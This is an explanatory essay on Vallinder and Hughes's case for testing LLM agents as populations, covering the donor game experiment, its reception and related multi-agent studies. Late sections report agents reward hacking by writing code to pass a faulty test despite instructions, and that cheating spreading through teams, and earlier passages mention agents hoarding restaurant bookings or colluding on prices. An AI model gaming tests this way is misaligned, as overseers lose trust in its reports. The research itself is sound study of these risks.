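# Aron Vallinder's argument for studying LLM agent populations as societies

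## Why test groups of agents as well as single models

Safety evaluations built around one model and one user can miss harms that appear only when many AI agents interact and learn from one another. Aron Vallinder, a philosopher, and Edward Hughes, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made that case in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) set up to make decisions or act towards a goal on someone's behalf, such as booking a table or choosing a car's route. Vallinder and Hughes want evaluators to add population-level tests, which score what a group of interacting agents produces rather than one model's answers. Single-model tests are still useful for questions that don't require a simulated society, such as whether a model will lie to its user.

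Vallinder trained in epistemology and decision theory. His PhD thesis at the London School of Economics was on Bayesian epistemology (how evidence should change degrees of belief) and normative uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral view is right). He later did research for *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on what people today owe to later generations. Vallinder had also written several papers with Erik J. Olsson on trust and communication in social networks, so his interest in groups began well before his interest in language models.

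Vallinder moved into AI through PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour with mentors in AI alignment. He spent the summer of 2024 there with Hughes as his mentor, and the resulting paper came out as a preprint that December. A three-page extended abstract under the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025), followed at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The two also gave a long joint interview in early 2025, Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. Several of the best-known points in the argument were made by Hughes in that interview, not by Vallinder.

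### Dilemmas, reputations and culture

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. For example, anyone who leaves a dirty mug in an office kitchen sink saves two minutes, but if everyone does it, there are no clean mugs.

One solution is indirect reciprocity, in which people help because a reputation for helping brings them help from third parties later. A woman who helps her neighbours move house may never need their help in return, but others on the street who remember what she did can help when she moves. A rule of helping only those with a good enough record can hold out against people who never help, provided that *qb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper gives up, *b* is what the person helped gains, and *q* is the chance that a potential helper knows the other person's record. If an hour of carrying saves the neighbour three hours, the rule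 survives as long as people know one another's records more than a third of the time.

*q* is a property of the street, not of the woman. In a bigger town, or one with less reliable gossip, *q* falls, and the same rule stops benefiting the same people who follow it. The rule has a second weakness, which also depends on how other people behave. People who help everybody do as well as people who check records first, so they can become common, and free riders can then exploit them. Justified punishment addresses this weakness by letting people refuse to help a defector without losing their own good reputation. It only works if onlookers know whom someone refused and how that person had behaved.

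Cultural evolution is change over time in socially transmitted information through variation, transmission and selection. A bread recipe evolves this way when cooks alter it, friends ask for copies, and people most often copy the versions that guests like. Vallinder said in the interview that, unlike genes, culture comes to people from teachers and peers as well as parents, and that people often change it with a goal in mind.

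Vallinder and Hughes hold that deployed LLM agents meet all three conditions. Agents vary because the underlying models differ and people prompt them differently. Behaviour passes from earlier models to later ones, and between agents through the text they exchange. Users and developers also favour the agents that do their job more effectively. Variation is hardly in doubt. The case for transmission between releases is weaker, since Vallinder and Hughes do not explain how a habit survives a developer's retraining. Selection matters most, because users keep the agents that please them and may not consider harm to strangers when they choose.

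### The argument step by step

Put in order, the case runs like this:

1. Many LLM agents will act for different principals (the people or organisations that an agent represents), and will interact as they do so.
2. Those interactions have effects on the group that no single exchange between a model and a person shows.
3. People will copy, revise and select agents over successive releases, so the behaviour of the population will drift.
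4. The main evaluations of 2024 did not look at groups of agents interacting over time.
5. Safety work should therefore add population-level tests to the tests it already has.

The forecast about many principals has held up. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agents that each serve a different user, reports that such delegation was growing rapidly by late 2026. Its examples include developers contributing to the same code repository and personal assistants arranging a group booking.

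Hammond, Chan and colleagues demonstrated a group effect in a driving experiment for *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on a convention of pulling left, taken from India. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together on one road, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Identical agents can also cause problems as a group. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), copies of one model reacted to a shared forecast in the same way and so crowded together. In one mix with human drivers, the agents averaged about 80 minutes, whereas an even split would have taken 60.

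Drift is the most speculative step in the argument. In the paper's experiment, a repeated giving game, cooperation rose over ten generations for one model and fell for another. But the design could not rule out a bias in how new agents rewrote the old strategies as the cause. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) tried to address this by adding a condition without selection.

Vallinder and Hughes give three examples of model evaluation in 2024: Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers; METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out tasks on their own; and AISI, the British government's AI Safety Institute. They write that none of these considered multi-agent interactions over time, which seems right. Their broader remark that testing rests mainly on single-turn exchanges fits METR badly, since its tasks take many steps. Academic researchers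 had also started putting groups of models into social dilemmas. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best of them kept the resource going only 54% of the time. But the tests that people consulted in 2024 when a new model came out included nothing of this kind.

### A table for seven o'clock

The paper gives a one-sentence example of an agent that makes many restaurant reservations and cancels most of them at the last minute. Hughes expanded on it in the interview. A user asks for a table at 7pm somewhere they will like. The agent books every restaurant within three blocks, asks the user which one they prefer, and cancels the rest. A human assistant would think this unethical and would find twenty bookings too tedious to make anyway, but software can make them easily.

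An invented example shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose a district has 20 restaurants with ten tables each, and 100 parties want to eat at seven. If every agent books one table, everyone eats and half the tables stay free. If every agent tries to book ten, the first 20 agents take all 200 tables and the other 80 parties get nothing. Shortly before seven, 180 tables come free again, too late for most of the parties that wanted them. No agent has disobeyed its user. Worse, each user now has reason to want an agent that books several tables, because a party whose agent books only one is the most likely to miss out. Hughes also argued that once the practice spreads, it becomes more important to have the assistant that books first.

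A single-model test could catch part of this. An evaluator who finds ten reservations for one dinner in the log could mark the model down. But the log will not show that other agents have a reason to do the same, and a tester who sees only one agent holding ten tables might reasonably consider it a nuisance and let it pass.

Real events have since come closer to Hughes's example. In November 2026 Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* reported that British restaurants were struggling with automated reservation requests as Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK. In San Francisco, Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, wondered whether people booking by hand could still get a sought-after table. The booking platform Resy banned bots after agents swarmed its restaurants, according to Faisal (2026),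 in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*. These complaints are about bots phoning for tables and quickly taking them, which is closer to Hughes's race to be first than to his mass cancellations.

Hughes doubts that any generic instruction, such as telling an agent to be considerate, would be enough, because what counts as cooperative changes with the circumstances. A driver should normally stop at a red light, but should creep a few centimetres past it if that saves someone behind from being run over. This argument is stronger for unfamiliar situations than for restaurants, where "book only what you will use" covers most cases. Vallinder also said in the interview that models told outright to cooperate did so quite successfully, but Hughes is worried about cases for which nobody has thought to write the instruction.

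### Moving norms and warranted trust

The same idea underlies Hughes's objection to what he called a narrow view of alignment, which is that we should work out what humans want and then make the AI want that. He finds this view mostly in the popular media and thinks it fails for two reasons. First, what people want differs from place to place. He cited the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's remark that almost any taboo in one society is acceptable in some other. Second, norms change, so a model that mirrors the values of its training date will become outdated. Hughes added that many alignment researchers already think in these dynamic terms.

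Changing norms alone don't justify testing groups of agents, because a developer could retrain a model every year and still test it on its own. Vallinder's argument also needs the agents themselves to help change the norms, as they would if mass booking became normal because everyone's assistant did it. In that case, tests should measure which norms the group ends up with.

Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, asked Vallinder how developers should build their systems today. Vallinder said he had no grand vision, but that the best way to create trust is to create an environment where others are actually trustworthy. He said this will probably take "certain standards or regulations" for how agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly notes that human societies have norms, laws and institutions that limit failures of cooperation, and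 that the equivalents for AI agents are mostly not in place.

Labenz had raised the concern that customers may not want a considerate machine. He was not sure he would buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice him for the greater good. Vallinder replied that it depends on the interaction. People will want their agents to cooperate where both sides gain, and nobody should want agents that collude on prices. His reply settles when cooperation is good, but not who would pay for the first considerate booking agent. A common standard is attractive here because a firm loses little by obeying a rule that also binds its rivals.

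Hughes gave the historical example of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps with grazing records going back to 1517. Under a rule from that year, no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter, and a local official could fine anyone who broke it. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied the village and then turned to laboratory experiments, because she could not go back to the seventeenth century and see what happened when enforcement stopped. Researchers could similarly use population-level tests to try out a rule on a simulated group of agents before anyone imposes it on a real one.

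### Where the argument sits in cooperative AI

Hughes was already familiar with most of these ideas. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a field of research into helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. It described alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, in which a machine should carry out a person's instructions, and cooperative AI as a mainly "horizontal" one, in which several principals want different things and all of their preferences count. If alignment succeeds completely, a user and their agent share one goal, and the remaining problem is between that pair and other users and their agents. The restaurant example starts from this situation.

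Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the perspective of an individual, who wants to do well among others, from that of a planner, who cares how the whole population fares. Vallinder and Hughes are asking for tests from the planner's perspective, whereas testing one model's helpfulness reflects the individual's.

Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty that again includes Hughes, extended the argument under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". They claim that capable, aligned agents, even with very similar objectives, can still produce disastrous outcomes together. This is a stronger reason for population-level tests than the point about shifting norms, because it applies even if every agent is aligned. They sort the failures by what the agents want and what their designers intended. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, conflict is failure among agents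 with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. They list selection pressures as a risk factor and use Vallinder and Hughes's experiment as a case study, though they rank Gemini's cooperation below GPT-4's, the reverse of the original ranking. They also have their own version of the restaurant story, which they class as a conflict and call very low-stakes.

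They are also more open than Vallinder and Hughes about why such tests are hard to arrange. Researchers are still working out which chains of events an evaluation should look for. And if two companies' agents will interact after release, the companies may have to test them together first, which means showing a competitor an unreleased product.

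## The donor game experiment and its reception

The experiment behind the argument uses the donor game, in which one player may give up resources so that another receives a larger amount. Vallinder and Hughes ran it with three models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each group had 12 agents, all running on the same model. Over ten generations, the Claude groups on average became much more generous, the Gemini groups continued to give little, and the GPT-4o groups gave less and less.

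### The rules

Every agent starts with 10 units. Before play begins, it reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. One first-generation Claude agent, for instance, decided to give 40% in the first round and then the average of the three donations it could see, keeping its donations between 10% and 70%.

In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor decides how many units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Donors and recipients switch roles in the next round. The agents know that they should finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive. They don't know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to stop giving in the last one.

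After the last round, the six richest agents advance to the next generation and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and final scores and must adapt this advice into its own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes intend this step to represent users and developers replacing underperforming agents. Everyone then starts again with 10 units. A run lasts ten generations, and each model had five runs. Because whoever receives in the final round has an advantage, each generation plays the game twice, with the roles swapped, and the program ranks agents by their average score.

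Vallinder and Hughes also say that no two agents ever meet twice, so that nobody can repay a particular partner. This can't be literally true, because each agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds. Strict alternation cuts that to six, since two agents who both donate in odd rounds can never meet. The repeats probably did little harm, as a donor has no record of earlier meetings beyond what the program shows it.

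The program shows the donor a trace, a short record of past donations. Suppose a donor meets Ann in round 4. The trace shows what share of her resources Ann gave Bob in round 3, what share Bob gave Carol in round 2, and what share Carol gave Dan in round 1. If Ann gave Bob nothing, she looks like a free rider, but the donor can also see whether Bob had been stingy to Carol, in which case Ann's refusal was justified. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes compared this to policing and pointed out that the same information exposes an Ann who gives generously to a known defector. The models had been unable to use a full history, and the trace was meant to be the least information that could support justified punishment.

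### How small differences compound

After 12 rounds, agents finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, about 394 if everyone gives half, and about 37 if everyone gives 20%. Vallinder and Hughes state only the maximum, but the other figures follow from the rules. Let *x* be what a donor holds before a round, *y* what the recipient holds, and *d* the share donated. After the round, the donor has (1 − *d*)*x*, the recipient has *y* + 2*dx*, and they swap roles. Over many rounds, the factor by which the group's resources grow each round settles at *d* + √(*d*² − *d* + 1). This factor is 2 if everyone gives everything, about 1.37 if they give half, and about 1.12 if they give 20%, and the differences compound with each round.

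The charts therefore exaggerate how differently the models behaved. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz put Claude's groups at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units and Gemini's at a couple of hundred. A group can reach about 3,500 by always giving 75% and about 200 by always giving 42%, so giving less than twice as much produces 17 times the wealth. Labenz also said that GPT-4o's line looked like zero, but a group that never donates still has the 10 units per agent it started with. GPT-4o's groups finished with between 10 and 40 units per agent.

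### What the three models did

In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. The strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print help explain the difference. One tenth-generation GPT-4o agent starts by donating 6% and raises its donation if anyone in the trace gave more than 50%, but it never gives more than 42% itself, so if every agent followed its rule, none would ever trigger an increase. A tenth-generation Claude agent starts by donating 62%, then gives a weighted average of the donations in the trace plus 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89%. Donations in a population of such agents would soon reach the cap.

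Two of Claude's five runs failed to produce cooperation. In those runs the first generation gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups end up in mutual defection if their initial generosity is below some threshold. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because even if starting generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starts one time in ten.

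Vallinder and Hughes write in their discussion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 15% to 95%. In the 2025 abstract, they dropped "reliably" and described an overall trend with substantial variance between runs. The GPT-4o result is more consistent, since all five runs declined, though by tiny amounts. More runs would have been affordable, since each cost $10.21 for Claude, $6.90 for GPT-4o and $0.09 for Gemini, or about $86 in total for the 15 main runs. Vallinder and Hughes plot ten more Claude runs in the supplement but do not report whether the threshold held in them.

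It is also unclear why Claude's groups improved. Agents survive by finishing ahead of others in their group, and a group in which nobody donates keeps six survivors, the same number as a rich one. Since every donation helps a rival, generous agents should last only if others reward them. Vallinder and Hughes found that selection favoured more generous agents in six of the ten generations in Claude's best run and in two in GPT-4o's. They take Claude's figure as a sign that its groups had norms that rewarded cooperators, but six out of ten is hardly better than chance.

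The other possible explanation for the trend is the rewriting step. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If this drove the trend, the trend reflects how each model edits advice more than any norm in the group. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge the problem and propose testing new agents against a fixed background population, which they had not done.

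The results were similar when recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of twice. Claude's groups still improved, Gemini's changed little, and GPT-4o's declined.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a finite number of rounds. Self-interested players would defect in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the start. But their proof assumes that players know when the game ends, and these agents did not. Their more serious objection is that the program gives every donor an accurate record of what others have done, whereas agents dealing with strangers may have to rely on gossip, some of it false. Zhu and colleagues also found that chat models often cooperate when it doesn't serve their interests, so a group may be generous even if its members haven't worked out that generosity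 benefits them.

### Punishment, just and unjust

In a second version of the game, donors could also use costly punishment, giving up some of their own units to remove twice as many from the recipient. On average, Claude's groups finished richer than in the version without punishment, Gemini's much poorer, and GPT-4o's about the same. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can make use of the mechanism. But Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 14.29% for Gemini. For Claude, that is about four punishments in the 7,200 encounters across five runs, counting both games in each generation.

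Four punishments can't have made five groups richer, but the threat of punishment might have, because the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. The gains could also be luck, given how much Claude's runs varied anyway. Gemini's losses are easier to explain. Punishment destroys both parties' units, and when survival depends on rank, giving up one unit to destroy two of a rival's can seem worthwhile.

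Agents can also punish by refusing to give, and the trace should have mattered most for judging these refusals. When Vallinder and Hughes cut it to a single step, Claude's improvement became weaker and Gemini's small gains disappeared. One would expect this if agents were using the second step to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, but also if they were using the extra steps to judge how generous the group was overall.

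Hughes told Cognitive Revolution that preliminary experiments pointed to the second explanation. Claude seemed to punish an agent that had refused a defector just as much as it punished a plain defector. The printed Claude strategy fits his description, and may be worse. Suppose that Ann gave Bob 30% and that Carol, further back in the trace, gave 50%. Under the strategy's formula, Ann receives about 46% if Bob had given only 10% himself, and about 60% if he had given 80%. Ann therefore gets more for giving little to a generous agent than to a stingy one. If she gave less than 24%, Bob's own giving doesn't affect what she receives. This is only one agent's strategy, but Vallinder and Hughes chose it at random to represent Claude's tenth generation.

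Other researchers have found similar bluntness by asking models to judge behaviour. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps or refuses another. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations, but they disagreed about refusing people with bad ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller relative of the Sonnet model in the donor game, came close to image scoring, a rule that counts all help as good and all refusals as bad. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged in much the same way when given only the basic facts of a three-player game.

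In a simulated population where everyone agrees on each person's reputation, Pires and colleagues found about 51% cooperation under image scoring and about 96% under a stricter rule, which approves of refusing to help bad people and disapproves of helping them. But when people form private opinions of one another, cooperation collapses under the stricter rule and holds up better under image scoring. Claude's failure to tell just from unjust punishment is therefore a limitation in the donor game, where every donor sees accurate records, but might be less of one where opinions are private.

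### How much depends on the prompt

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge several limits of the design. Each group's agents all ran on the same model, the donor game is only one social dilemma, and real models aren't released in discrete generations. They also hadn't searched extensively for prompts that might make particular models more cooperative. This last limit matters most for the ranking, since a prompt that happened to suit Claude would produce the same charts.

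Vallinder described some informal trials to Cognitive Revolution. A gentle reminder that helping others brings help later did surprisingly little for GPT-4o, unlike an outright instruction to cooperate. But GPT-4o became far more generous when he gave every agent the same scores on the "big five", the standard trait scales in psychology, choosing values he thought would favour cooperation. He never saw GPT-4o improve from one generation to the next, as Claude had. Even a group that mixed all three models scored only slightly above GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time.

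Evidence from other games suggests that wording can matter a good deal. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs described in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and the description affected how often they cooperated. The size of the payoffs can also affect cooperation, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of five commercial models.

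On the other side, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game about contributing to a common pot, retold as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B remained highly cooperative and o1-mini still tended to defect, although the retold version was run only once. A large gap between two models can evidently persist when the story changes. It is unknown whether the gap between Claude and GPT-4o would persist too, because nobody systematically varied the donor game's wording in 2024.

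### Is Claude nicer?

The press mostly treated the paper as a contest. The Decoder called Claude the "clear winner" in *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds* and said it consistently developed stable cooperation, which overlooks the two failed runs. But the article also reported that the groups were not mixed, that the game was simple, and that AIs could cooperate to fix prices.

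In an online debate about takeovers by humans and by AI, one commenter quoted the sentence containing "reliably" and cited other studies to support a guess that Claude is probably more altruistic than the median Western human. The experiment had no human players, so it can't support that comparison. The commenter did add that the models had nothing of their own to lose, which might make them more generous than people with real money at stake.

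Labenz called his episode "Claude Cooperates!" He thought the chart appealed to people partly because it felt right, and those already fond of Claude could feel "validated by science".

This reading is doubtful because the experiment compared only one model from each company, and the models were not of the same class. A run with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model, cost less than 1% as much as a run with Claude. Later Claude models also differ too widely from one another for Claude as a whole to be called nice or nasty. Across ten cooperation games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 71%.

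Hughes drew a different lesson, telling Cognitive Revolution that the differences between the three models pointed to a "blind spot in our evaluations". He had half expected the models to behave alike because their developers compete on the same benchmarks. If one model had scored near zero on a public benchmark and a competing model had scored 3,000, he argued, the first model's developer would have tried to find out why and adjusted its training. Hughes had no commercial reason to promote the ranking, since it put his own employer's model well behind Anthropic's.

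Vallinder was similarly restrained when he announced the paper on social media in December 2024, mentioning only "considerable differences across models" without saying which model did best. In a later talk, *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents*, he described the results as initial findings and argued for more extensive benchmarks.

The blind-spot reading needs much less support from the data. It requires only that models which look similar on the usual tests can behave very differently in a group, even if Claude sometimes fails or loses its lead under some prompts. The gap between GPT-4o's five declining runs and Claude's best ones is too large to be noise. But a test of individual agents might also have found the difference. In the first generation, before any interaction, one Claude agent's strategy was to open with a donation of 40%, and one GPT-4o agent's was to open with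 20%.

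## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from single agents?

The case for population-level tests depends most on the claim that interactions between agents have effects that don't appear in any single exchange with a model. If evaluators could predict what a thousand copies of an agent would do together by carefully testing one, they would have little reason to simulate the thousand.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

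Vallinder and Hughes call the group outcomes they care about "emergent", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the behaviour doesn't appear in an ordinary test, where one user talks to one model. It can mean that the behaviour can't be predicted from any measurement of a single agent. Or it can mean that the outcome depends on chance early events, so two identical groups may reach different outcomes.

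Group behaviour that doesn't appear when one agent is tested alone can sometimes still be predicted from how individuals behave. A test drive of one car on an empty road never produces a traffic jam, but an engineer who has measured how drivers brake behind a slowing car can predict one fairly well. In other cases, even full knowledge of the individuals may not be enough. Which of two identical cafés becomes more popular may depend on where the first few customers happen to sit, so the owners may be unable to predict it even if they know exactly how customers choose.

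The donor game supports the claim about ordinary tests, since a developer couldn't have predicted from the usual scores of 2024 that GPT-4o's groups would stay poor while Claude's often grew rich. It partly supports the claim about chance, because Claude's runs varied widely and the successful ones began with slightly more generous first generations. It doesn't support the claim that single-agent measurements can't predict the group's behaviour, because Vallinder and Hughes never tried to make such a prediction. They wrote that group outcomes are hard to predict "from purely theoretical considerations", which leaves open whether theory and measurements together could predict them.

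### Why a mixture is not an average

Vallinder described to Cognitive Revolution a mixed group that did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone. The group began with four agents from each of three models, and the six newcomers in every later generation included two from each. He thought that the more selfish GPT-4o agents did well at first by exploiting the others' generosity, and that the others then noticed and gave less.

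A rough calculation suggests that much of this could happen even if no agent changed the share it gives. Suppose Claude agents always give 75% of what they hold, Gemini agents 42% and GPT-4o agents 15%. These shares would make single-model groups about as rich as they actually were. In separate groups, the agents would finish with about 3,500, 200 and 26 units respectively, an average of about 1,240. In a group with four of each, the average is only about 170. Claude's donations grow only if the agents that receive them pass them on, and two-thirds of the recipients keep most of what they get.

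The GPT-4o agents would also finish with the most units, about 250 each compared with 100 for each Claude agent, so they would survive. By the third generation they would make up eight of the twelve agents, and the average would fall to about 54 units, compared with 10 to 40 for GPT-4o alone. This is close to what Vallinder reported. His explanation may still be right, but it isn't needed to account for the low score.

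So a mixture can do much worse than the average of its parts and still be predictable. The calculation used only how much each agent gives, and it would fail if agents' responses to one another mattered more. Labenz asked what would happen to one or two GPT-4o agents in a flourishing Claude society. Vallinder hadn't run that experiment, but he guessed that they would not thrive, because Claude agents give less to those who have defected. If every agent gave a fixed share whatever its partner did, the newcomers would do very well, so predicting the result would require measuring how Claude agents respond to a stingy partner as well as how generous they are on average.

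### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured responses of this kind and used them to predict what a large group would do. Their groups had 1,000 agents, all running on mistral:7b, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post, such as one saying that the police should be defunded, and was told how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. It then answered yes or no when asked whether to share it. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start, and the program asked an agent again whenever more of the accounts it followed had shared it.

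Baumann and Starnini then gave the same prompt to single agents, 200 times for each combination of *m* sharing contacts out of *k*. Call the resulting chance of a yes *f*(*m*, *k*). An agent that ends up with *m* sharing contacts has had *m* chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

If an agent shares 20% of the time when one contact has shared and 50% of the time when two have, the probability that it will have shared by the time two contacts have is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. An existing theory of cascades uses these probabilities to forecast how many agents in the network will share. The chance that a given contact has shared depends on how many agents share, which depends on that chance, so the forecast is the lowest level of sharing at which the two are consistent.

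The forecasts closely matched the full simulations on three kinds of network, including the point at which a post suddenly spreads to most of the group. For the post about the police, the simulated cascades started slightly earlier than predicted.

The method stopped working when Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts an agent had and kept only the fraction that had shared. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the simplified method predicted that a post could spread through the group if 1% of agents or fewer shared it at the start, but the share actually needed was between 4% and 13%. The method's average gave far too much weight to agents with many contacts, which are rare but share more readily.

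For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the error went the other way. An agent with three contacts shared the post 82% of the time after one of them had, but the averaged response was 45%. The simplified forecast therefore failed to predict a cascade that grew from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, no standard correction for the shape of the network would fix it.

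Averages can also mislead without any network. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine saw a prompt containing a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each agent. Each condition had 24 groups, and across those groups the two conditions used exactly the same prompts. Gemini agents requested resource A 142 times out of 216 in one condition and 144 times in the other. Yet 13 groups completed all eight of their jobs when the numbers differed, and only one did when the numbers were the same. An evaluator who gave every prompt to a single agent and averaged the answers would have seen no difference between the conditions, but one who kept the answers separate and knew which agents would be grouped together might have predicted the result.

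Inferring individual behaviour from a group's results is no more reliable. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that people had played on the same networks. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. But on one network, cooperation rates varied more than twice as much between individual people as between individual agents, and people also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. A good score on a population-level test is therefore weak evidence of how the group would behave if circumstances changed.

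### How far the objection goes

Baumann and Starnini predicted the behaviour of a group of LLM agents from measurements of a single agent, which refutes the general claim that this can't be done. But they acknowledge that their setup made agreement between prediction and simulation likely. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, and the measurement used the same prompt as the simulation. They tested one model with one prompt and four posts, and the agents decided only whether to share. Agents that remember earlier encounters would need a separate measurement for each relevant history.

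The number of queries this requires grows quickly. Baumann and Starnini made about two million queries per post, even though only *m* and *k* varied. In the donor game, a donor sees up to three past donations, and three whole-number percentages allow about a million combinations, before counting what each player holds or which strategy the donor has written. A full run of ten generations takes only 1,440 decisions. Researchers could measure a sample of cases and fit a curve, but running the group to see what it does seems to take less computation.

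Pires and colleagues found a more efficient way to predict group behaviour from individual judgements. They summarised each language model's norm as four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of helping or refusing someone with a good or bad reputation. They then put these probabilities into a mathematical model of 100 people who always help, never help, or help only those with good reputations, and who tend to copy whoever is doing better.

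Small quirks in a model's judgements could have large effects. GPT-4o's norm was close to a lenient rule that would sustain about 75% cooperation, but the model sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone good, which made cooperation low. The forecast also depended on facts about the group, such as whether its members agreed on one another's reputations.

These forecasts assume that people accept a model's verdicts completely, and Pires and colleagues did not check them against a real group. They are useful for identifying norms that might undermine cooperation, but Baumann and Starnini's matched simulations are stronger evidence that single-agent tests can replace group tests.

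### When agents work together

Three studies from late 2026 looked at agents doing more realistic work. None cites Vallinder and Hughes, though all three cite Hammond and colleagues' report, which uses the donor game as a case study. They reached similar conclusions from their own experiments.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass the tests, and required them to report a task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest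 work.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this problem. Ordinary isolated tests do miss it, but several of the experiments show how a single-agent test could catch it. In one, Vaid planted a real cheater's code in the record as a teammate's accepted work, and all 84 agents that saw it cheated. That test needs only one agent and a text file, not a live team. The file may not be necessary either, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, though they had seen no other agent cheat.

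Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. This is good evidence that cheating spreads, but it doesn't show that the spread was unpredictable. Vaid might have been able to predict it from a response curve like Baumann and Starnini's. The effect is also not universal. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

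Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured which goal the single agent and the team each gave up.

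Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator therefore can't predict the gap on one task from the gap on another.

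The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Programmers kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in the news task.

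Srinivasan and colleagues say that operators can't predict what a team will do from single-agent evaluations. However, their single agent had the whole job, while each programmer in the team had an eighth of it. A closer comparison would give one agent a single module, tell it that others are writing the rest, and see whether it checks the finished program.

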